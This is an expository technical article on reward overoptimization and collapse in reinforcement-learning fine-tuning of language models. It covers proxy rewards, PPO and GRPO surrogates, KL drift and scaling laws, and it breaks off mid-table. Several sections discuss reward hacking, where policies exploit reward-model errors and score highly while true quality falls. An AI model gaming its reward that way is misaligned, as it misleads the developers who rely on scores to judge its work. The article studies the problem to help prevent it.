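# Abrupt reward collapse in reinforcement learning from model feedback

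## What a proxy reward and a surrogate objective are, and how they stop being valid

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model can already write fluent text, and fine-tuning makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it to make chat assistants follow instructions and to make models better at mathematics and programming. A model can improve for hundreds of updates and then lose its gains within a few more. Researchers call such a sharp, severe loss *collapse*.

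In reinforcement learning from model feedback, the score and the update rule are both approximations. They hold for models close to the ones they were derived from, so they can stop being valid as training changes the model.

### One round of training

The training program draws a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A scorer gives every answer a number. An optimiser then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The next round begins with the changed model.

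For any prompt $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. This distribution is the *policy*. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that all these methods try to increase, the expected reward:

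$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

In this formula, $R$ should be the quality people actually want (the *true reward*), but nobody can measure that for every answer in a long training run, so developers use a *proxy reward* instead. The expectation is over answers from the current policy, which changes at every update, but the available answers often come from a slightly older policy, so developers replace the expectation with a *surrogate objective*. The *validity region* of either replacement is the set of policies for which it still points towards real improvement.

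Either the proxy reward or the surrogate objective can stop being valid while the other remains valid. For example, a run that samples fresh answers for every update but scores them with a flawed reward model makes accurate updates towards the wrong goal. A run that learns from an outdated policy's answers can make the current policy worse, even if an exact checker scores those answers correctly.

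### The proxy reward

The classic proxy is a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers from human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard fit. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the model's scores $r$ should satisfy

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

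If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score fits the data equally well. Other proxies include the grade from a *judge model* (a language model instructed to grade answers) and agreement with the majority of the policy's own answers.

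*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the *proxy gap* as an answer's true reward minus its proxy reward. Early in training, a high proxy reward usually means a good answer. Strong optimisation then shifts the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the scorer's training data, where surface features such as length or a confident tone can dominate the score. Even a gap that is small on average can cause trouble, because training pushes the policy towards high scores, and some of the highest go to answers that the scorer overrates. Programs that check a final answer have a similar problem. As Wang and colleagues point out, such a program gives full marks to a correct guess with made-up reasoning, so it is exact only if the final answer is all that matters.

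The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far enough to exploit weaknesses of the reward model. However, the penalty does not cap how far the policy can drift, and $\beta$ does not depend on where the validity region ends. With $\beta = 0.1$, ten units of KL subtract one point from the objective, so a move of that size still raises the objective if it increases the proxy reward by two points.

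### The surrogate objective

Generating answers is slow, so trainers often take several updates from each batch, or let generation continue on an old copy of the model while training proceeds. Either way the samples come from a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that is no longer the current one. The standard correction weights each token by its *importance ratio*,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

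where $y_{<t}$ is the text of the answer before token $t$. Multiplying the ratio by the token's *advantage* $A$, an estimate of how much better than usual the outcome was, gives the surrogate $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho_t A]$.

At $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$ every ratio equals 1, and the surrogate has the same gradient as ordinary training on fresh samples. The surrogate becomes less accurate as $\pi_\theta$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, because the ratio corrects the probability of one token, but the text before that token still appears as often as it did under the old policy. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the answer, but that product can quickly become extreme. For example, a thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. A few samples would then outweigh the rest of the batch.

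Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the remedy that most later methods inherit. Their algorithm, PPO, *clips* the ratio to the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ gave an average score of 0.82 across seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy, mostly because of a very low score on one task. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but they show what can happen when an optimiser maximises the surrogate without a clip or penalty.

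PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and computes the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $s_r$ of their rewards. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, then gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The full objective, in the form Shen and colleagues give, averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers, and subtracts the KL penalty. Let $c_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped minimum for token $t$ of answer $i$, with $A_i$ as the advantage, and let $\bar{c}_i$ be its mean over all the tokens of that answer. The objective is then

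$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{mean}(\bar{c}_1,\dots,\bar{c}_G)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$, which gives 1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

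After a few updates on this batch, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, individual tokens might look like this:

| Token taken from | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Term in the surrogate | Does the reward term still push? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.91 | Yes, upwards |
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 | No |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.8 × (−0.58) = −0.46 | No |
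| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.3 × (−0.58) = −0.75 | Yes, downwards |

The clip removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, but keeps the gradient if the probability has moved the wrong way. A clipped token's probability can still change, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. The clip also measures change only from the policy that generated the batch, which the trainer keeps replacing. Fifty rounds of modest updates can therefore add up to a policy far from where the run began, and only the KL term in the objective penalizes that drift.

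Dividing by the standard deviation can make small errors in a proxy reward matter a lot. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If a reward model gave the first set of scores, the 0.01 lead may well be noise, yet the update would weight it as heavily as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness. Skipping the division removes this bias but gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers.

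### Measuring how far a policy has moved

*Drift* is the distance between the policy and some starting point, and researchers measure it in three main ways. KL divergence compares behaviour:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the *nat*. If a policy always gives one particular answer that the reference gives one time in a hundred, its divergence from the reference is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the divergence has to be estimated from samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) covers this problem at length.

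*Parameter distance* is the size of $\theta - \theta_0$, the difference between the network's current parameters and its starting ones. *Cumulative learning rate* is the sum of the learning rate over all updates so far, where the learning rate is the multiplier that sets the size of each update. It can be calculated without examining the model. For example, 32 updates at a rate of $10^{-6}$ and 320 updates at $10^{-7}$ both give $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures.

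These measures can disagree. Successive updates may point the same way or cancel, so two runs with equal cumulative learning rates can end up at very different parameter distances. Equal parameter distances can in turn mean very different changes in behaviour, because a network's output changes a lot along some directions in parameter space and very little along others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) have evidence on this second point in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned models on new tasks and looked for a quantity that would predict how much old ability the models lost. KL from the original model predicted this forgetting well, with a quadratic curve explaining 96% of the variance in a toy image task and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes did not track forgetting consistently. Forgetting is a different failure from collapse, though, so a measure that predicts forgetting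 may not predict collapse.

*Staleness* is the number of updates by which the policy that generated the samples lags behind the policy being trained. Song and colleagues stress that a lag of 16 updates does not determine the distance between the two policies, because that distance also depends on the learning rate and on whether the updates point in the same direction.

"The KL" can mean several things, including the KL per token and the KL of a whole answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that the KL of a whole answer is the sum of the expected KLs at its successive tokens, so 0.005 nats per token, which looks harmless, comes to 5 nats over a thousand tokens. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows why the total matters, since a KL limit that looks tight can still allow a drastic change in behaviour. Its experiments trained a language model in the role of a teacher,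 with a reward based on sentiment and a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. The trained policies came to prefer empty replies, which added little KL. Longer conversations with the same total budget allowed less KL per token, but where behaviour changed at all, it moved further from the original, because the policy could use much of the budget on a single switch to empty replies and then stay silent for the rest of the transcript.

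The order of the two policies also matters. The penalty above averages over the current policy's answers, while Shenfeld and colleagues average over the original model's. In the example of the single repeated answer, the first version gives 4.6 nats and the second is infinite, because the new policy never produces the old policy's other answers. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that enforcing either version gave similar results in short runs with 8-billion-parameter models, and conjectures that longer runs may separate them. The reference policy can also change during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats a KL that climbs without bound as an early sign of drift. One of its fixes is to replace the reference with the current policy about every 100 steps, which resets the measured KL to zero without changing the current policy.

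### Two patterns called collapse

Sometimes the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers usually call this *overoptimization* when the fall is gradual. Wang and colleagues say that this kind of failure rarely looks like total breakdown in large models, because the answers still look good to the scorer. But the breakdown can be total. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded networks for agreeing with their own majority vote. In some runs, the reward rose to its maximum of one while accuracy fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every input.

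Detecting this pattern takes a separate test on held-out problems, but the test alone doesn't identify the cause. *What Broke & Why* lists other faults that can cause the same symptom even when nothing is wrong with the reward, such as a prompt format that differs between training and testing, or a training loss that wrongly includes text returned by a search tool.

In the other pattern, the training reward itself drops. Song and colleagues study this pattern using an automatic checker as the scorer. They define collapse as an abrupt, severe fall in the average reward of the training samples, and use accuracy on separate problems as supporting evidence. They attribute it to the policy leaving the region where the surrogate is reliable, so that updates meant to raise the reward make it collapse. This failure at least shows up in the training log, though not necessarily early, since some of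 their runs improved on both training and test problems before losing those gains.

The term "reward collapse" also has an older meaning. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) used it for a reward model that, after training on rankings, gives every prompt the same distribution of scores. This is a defect in the reward model and can occur without any change in the policy.

Papers also differ on when a collapse begins. Song and colleagues check the copies of the policy that generate samples, and date the *onset* to the first copy that shows the drop. In their main experiments, they renew these copies every 8, 16 or 32 updates. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which studies rewards for shorter reasoning, requires average reasoning length to be below a threshold (500 tokens on one mathematics test) and accuracy to be at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive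 steps. Under that rule, a failure that reversed after 100 steps would not count, however deep it was. Onset times from the two papers therefore cannot be compared without adjustment.

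## Optimising a reward model when the true reward is known

Overoptimization is hard to measure because someone has to judge the true quality of the policy's answers at many points in a run, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing people with a large reward model, whose score they defined as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgements, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the resulting answers with the large one. Their policies were GPT-3-generation models, but later studies still use the design and test the paper's formulas.

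### The experiment

The large "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. A policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, generated 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one unit was one standard deviation.

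They applied two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Selection still changes the distribution of answers, so best-of-n also drifts from the reference, by an amount that follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the percentile of an answer's proxy score, from 0 to 1. Under the reference policy $u$ is uniform, and the best of $n$ answers has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

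$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of 10 answers costs 1.4 nats, and the best of 1,000 costs 5.9.

### Two laws and their peaks

In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

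The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further drift counteracts that rise.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $a^2/4b$ when $d = a/2b$, where the slope $a - 2bd$ is zero. (A figure caption in the paper labels $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL is four times its value at the peak.

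For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$. The slope reaches zero at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain peaks at $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. This distance is $e$ times the distance at the peak, and the KL is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the KL at the peak, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at a KL of $e^3 \approx 20$ nats and falls back to zero at $e^5 \approx 148$ nats.

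| KL from the reference (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true reward | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 | 93% |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 | 62% |
| 148.4 | 12.18 | 0.00 | 0% |

This failure is gradual. A run that drifts to twice the ideal KL loses about 7% of its gain. The decline is also gradual in training time. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Such a run that peaked at step 1,000 would return to its starting quality around step 2,700, and an occasional check with a trusted scorer would catch the decline long before that.

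A smooth formula can't show a sudden drop, so the case for gradual decline depends on how well the formulas fit. The authors chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then extrapolated correctly to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it is probably wrong near the start of a run, but the authors kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

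The peak could have been partly predicted before training. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ worked for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. But the position of the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, so a modest error in $b$ gives a badly wrong stopping point. Lowering $b$ from 0.40 to 0.35 in the example moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. Such an error loses little of the available gain because the curve is flat near its peak. Stopping at 20 nats when the peak is at 41 still gives 95% of the gain, and stopping at 41 when the peak is at 20 gives 92%.

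Ordinary noise in the proxy would not cause the true reward to fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in proxy score, namely $\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$. If the two variances are equal, the expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy score. A decline requires another kind of error, which they mostly attribute to the policy moving away from the answers on which the proxy was trained.

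A larger policy did not find those errors sooner, although the authors had expected it to. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule. The authors also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that such behaviour might cause sudden changes that break the trends.

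### What a KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no higher true reward. The penalty only made a run settle at a smaller KL, so stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have produced the same true reward. They had some evidence that this result was sensitive to the training settings, so it doesn't show that penalties are useless in general. But it does mean that a developer who sets the penalty is still choosing a stopping point, and needs to know the KL at which the true reward peaks.

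The same KL can also represent different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, and its true reward began to decline at a much higher KL. A limit tuned on best-of-n samples would therefore stop a reinforcement learning run much too early. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. A tight KL limit can also allow a drastic change, as the experiments with empty replies showed, and with some faulty rewards a KL limit gives no protection.

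### The same curve without a separate reward model

*Direct alignment algorithms* train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Here $\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as an implicit reward, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy drift further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

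Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. In place of a gold reward they used the win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset. The win rate rose and fell with KL as before, and the reinforcement learning law fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so these data support a rise and fall without showing which of the two laws describes it better.

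Runs with large KL budgets did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL rose. Model size mattered more than it had in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised at all. The two results may be compatible. In direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation.

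Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons not fully determining the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability, whether they share all of the probability or almost none of it. If they share almost none, nearly all of it goes to the third answer, which was not in any comparison.

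### How the KL budget depends on the preference data

Gao and colleagues tested whether a proxy trained on more comparisons can be optimised safely for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Above that threshold, more data gave a higher true reward and less overoptimisation. Four passes over a small dataset were no better than one, whereas four times as many comparisons helped a good deal. However, $a$ and $b$ followed no clean formula as the dataset grew, so the 2022 laws could not be used to predict how much drift a given dataset supports.

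Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a deliberately simple model to derive how far a policy's expected true reward can rise above that of the reference policy. Every possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. For a given prompt, each answer is relevant with probability $p$, again independently. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of answers, which are chosen independently of the rewards and of the prompt. The reference policy is also independent of the rewards, so its expected reward is the overall mean. An informed policy uses the comparisons and the prompt to pick a relevant answer, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ nats. Its gain, $\Delta$, is its expected reward minus the overall mean.

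Drift imposes one limit. The reward of an answer picked by the reference policy is normally distributed, and a standard inequality between KL and expected values then gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

The tightest choice is $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, which yields $\Delta \le s\sqrt{2K}$.

The data impose another. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are relevant to the prompt. About any other answer the policy has learned nothing, so it can expect only the mean. At best it finds the highest of roughly $2pM$ random draws, and the expected value of that maximum is at most $s\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. Together,

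$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The paper also shows that a policy can come near this limit. The construction uses the comparisons to rank a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers by comparing every pair, and it achieves at least a constant times $s\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. The result also holds with noisy labels, but the constant then depends on the noise.

The recommended KL budget grows like $\ln(pM)$. With $p = 0.01$, the two upper limits meet at 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and at 8.7 nats for 300,000. Using 500 times as much data therefore adds 6.1 nats and raises the upper limit on the gain by a factor of only 1.8. Once $pM$ is large, each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats.

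This would supply the dependence on data that the best-of-n law lacks. Both the law and the theory give an early rise proportional to $d$. If $a$ is constant, a peak whose KL grows like $\ln M$ requires $b$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt{\ln M}$, and the height of the peak then grows like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which matches the theory. However, the theory does not produce the fall after the peak. The paper's proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, so expected proxy reward equals expected true reward. A larger budget therefore cannot lower expected true reward, and the gain levels off. The paper's warning that a budget above $\ln(pM)$ risks overoptimization is reasonable for real proxies, which are worse than this ideal, but it does not follow from the theorem.

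It would also be hard to calculate an actual budget from the formula. Nobody has measured $p$, which the authors call a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The two bounds can also be far apart. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound levels off at 8.7 nats and the guaranteed one at 2.0.

The authors tested the rate with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. But plain $\ln M$ explained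 99.0%, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the same proxy when labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better than $\ln M$ when labels were noiseless. The similar fits for the smallest proxy are unsurprising, since $\ln M$ only ran from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is nearly a straight line.

These fits describe the height of the peak, but the practical advice is about its location, which the authors did not fit against $M$. They also did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. As a check on the optimiser, they reweighted the same 8,192 sampled answers to imitate the ideal result of KL-penalised training, but this reweighting cannot reach a KL divergence above about 9 nats. It is still unknown whether the KL budget of a real training run should follow $\ln M$.

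### Runs that do not follow the curve

In both the 2022 laws and the 2026 theory, the true reward rises at first. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found exceptions. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with 0% or 25% label noise and four random seeds per setting. Then they applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In many runs the true reward rose and then fell, and noise made this pattern more pronounced. But with some proxies, the true reward fell from the first increase in $n$, so the best policy was the reference itself. In a few noisy runs, it stayed flat or fell over small and medium $n$ and then suddenly recovered, which they call "reward grokking".

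More data did not reliably postpone the fall in true reward. The pattern of a rise followed by a fall was clearest with less data. As a possible explanation, the authors suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on a large dataset may show up early, so that the true reward declines at once. Noisy labels and very small proxies may also account for some of the result. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that sets the KL budget from the number of comparisons alone. A developer following that rule with one of these proxies would have allowed several nats of drift when the right amount was zero.

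The recoveries depend on very few answers. At $n = 1{,}000$ the selected answer is on average at the 99.9th percentile of proxy score, and only about a dozen of a prompt's 12,600 answers rank higher. A sudden rise in this region means that the proxy happens to order its top few answers well but orders the ones below them badly. Khalaf and colleagues left the cause to future work.

They also offer a theorem on which shapes are possible. It states that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the expected true reward turns at most once as $n$ grows, which leaves four cases: steady improvement, a hump, a dip followed by recovery, and steady decline. The slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy percentiles is supposed to determine the case. As stated, the theorem is too broad. Let the true reward at percentile $u$ be $20u - 38u^2 + 21u^3$, which slopes upwards at both ends and should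 therefore give steady improvement. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

$$\frac{20n}{n+1} - \frac{38n}{n+2} + \frac{21n}{n+3}.$$

The true reward rises from 2.58 at $n=1$ to 2.73 at $n=2$, falls to 2.64 at $n=6$, and then climbs towards 3. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with $n$. The conclusion still holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, which may often be the case. But a developer who sees the true reward fall can't infer from the theorem that it will keep falling, or, if it recovers, that it won't fall again.

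The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can fall and then recover as $n$ grows. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused remark about tornadoes, which scored higher on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. By $n = 30{,}000$ the selected answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

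*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looks for failures at this finer scale. It compares matched answers from successive checkpoints of small training runs and sorts each change by whether the learned reward and the scores of two judge models rose or fell. A change counts as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the judge scores fell. In other changes, the learned reward and judge scores both fell, the judge scores rose while the learned reward fell, or the two judges disagreed. Of 1,920 changes, those from the most aggressive PPO runs had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.5% (95% interval 10.2% to 18.8%). Penalizing the reward model's uncertainty lowered the rate to about 11%, which is still inside that interval, so the benefit is unproven. In 3 of 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking although individual answers did. The study is small, and its judges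 are themselves proxies. But in some cases the learned reward and judge scores fell together, and a law that relates true reward to drift while the proxy keeps rising doesn't cover those cases.

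## Checking the reward model's accuracy while the policy changes

A fall in true reward shows that a policy has left the validity region, but only after the damage has begun. Researchers can also check the reward model itself by sampling answers from the policy at several points in a run, scoring them with both the reward model and a trusted scorer, and measuring how often the two agree.

### Why more data from the reference policy may not help

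In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a policy can usefully drift only so far because there are too few comparisons, so unlimited comparisons would remove the limit. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a real reward model would still have a limit even with unlimited comparisons.

A reward model usually can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so every fit leaves some errors. Training keeps those errors small on answers from the reference policy, because its data come from there. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of answers from policy $\pi$. With unlimited comparisons from the reference policy, training finds the parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ that minimise the loss on that policy's answers. If $\theta_\pi$ minimises the loss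 on the current policy's answers, then by definition

$$L_\pi(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \ge L_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal at the first update and usually differ afterwards. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. The shift does harm here because the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true rule. The inequality does not show how large the harm is.

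For example, suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. The reference policy nearly always writes fewer than 200 words, so people tend to prefer its longer answers, and the fitted model adds points for each word. Training then lengthens the answers. Once most of them exceed 200 words, a model fitted to the new answers would subtract points for each word, but the existing model still adds them. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the reference policy would make the estimated points per word more precise, but the estimate would still be wrong for the longer answers.

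### Refitting with weighted comparisons

New human comparisons of the current policy's answers would fix this. To avoid their cost, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and change how much each one counts. A comparison between answers $y_w$ and $y_l$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This weight is the importance ratio again, but computed for whole answers and applied to the reward model's loss instead of the policy's. In the example, the few comparisons between long answers get large weights, so the refitted model starts to subtract points for each word.

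With enough data the weighted fit becomes as good as $\theta_\pi$. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison and $W$ the largest possible weight. Let $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measure how easily this kind of reward model fits random noise, a quantity that shrinks as $N$ grows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted fit's loss exceeds the minimum by at most

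$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right).$$

Setting $W = 1$ gives the bound for an ordinary fit on an unchanged policy, but $W$ grows quickly as the policy drifts. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, at least one answer is at least $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as probable under the current policy as under the reference. Each weight is the product of two such ratios, so $W$ is at least the square of this, and the bound is useless for any realistic $N$.

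The language-model experiments therefore use a much weaker correction. Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They refit the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples. At each refit, they make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset PPO's critic and the optimiser's internal state.

This package worked well. The true reward came from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. For a 1-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the share of summaries that beat the dataset's own rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three random seeds. In five other combinations of model and task, with one seed each, the gain ranged from 3 to 28 points. It is less clear that the weights deserve the credit. A separate set of single-seed runs added the changes one at a time:

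| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
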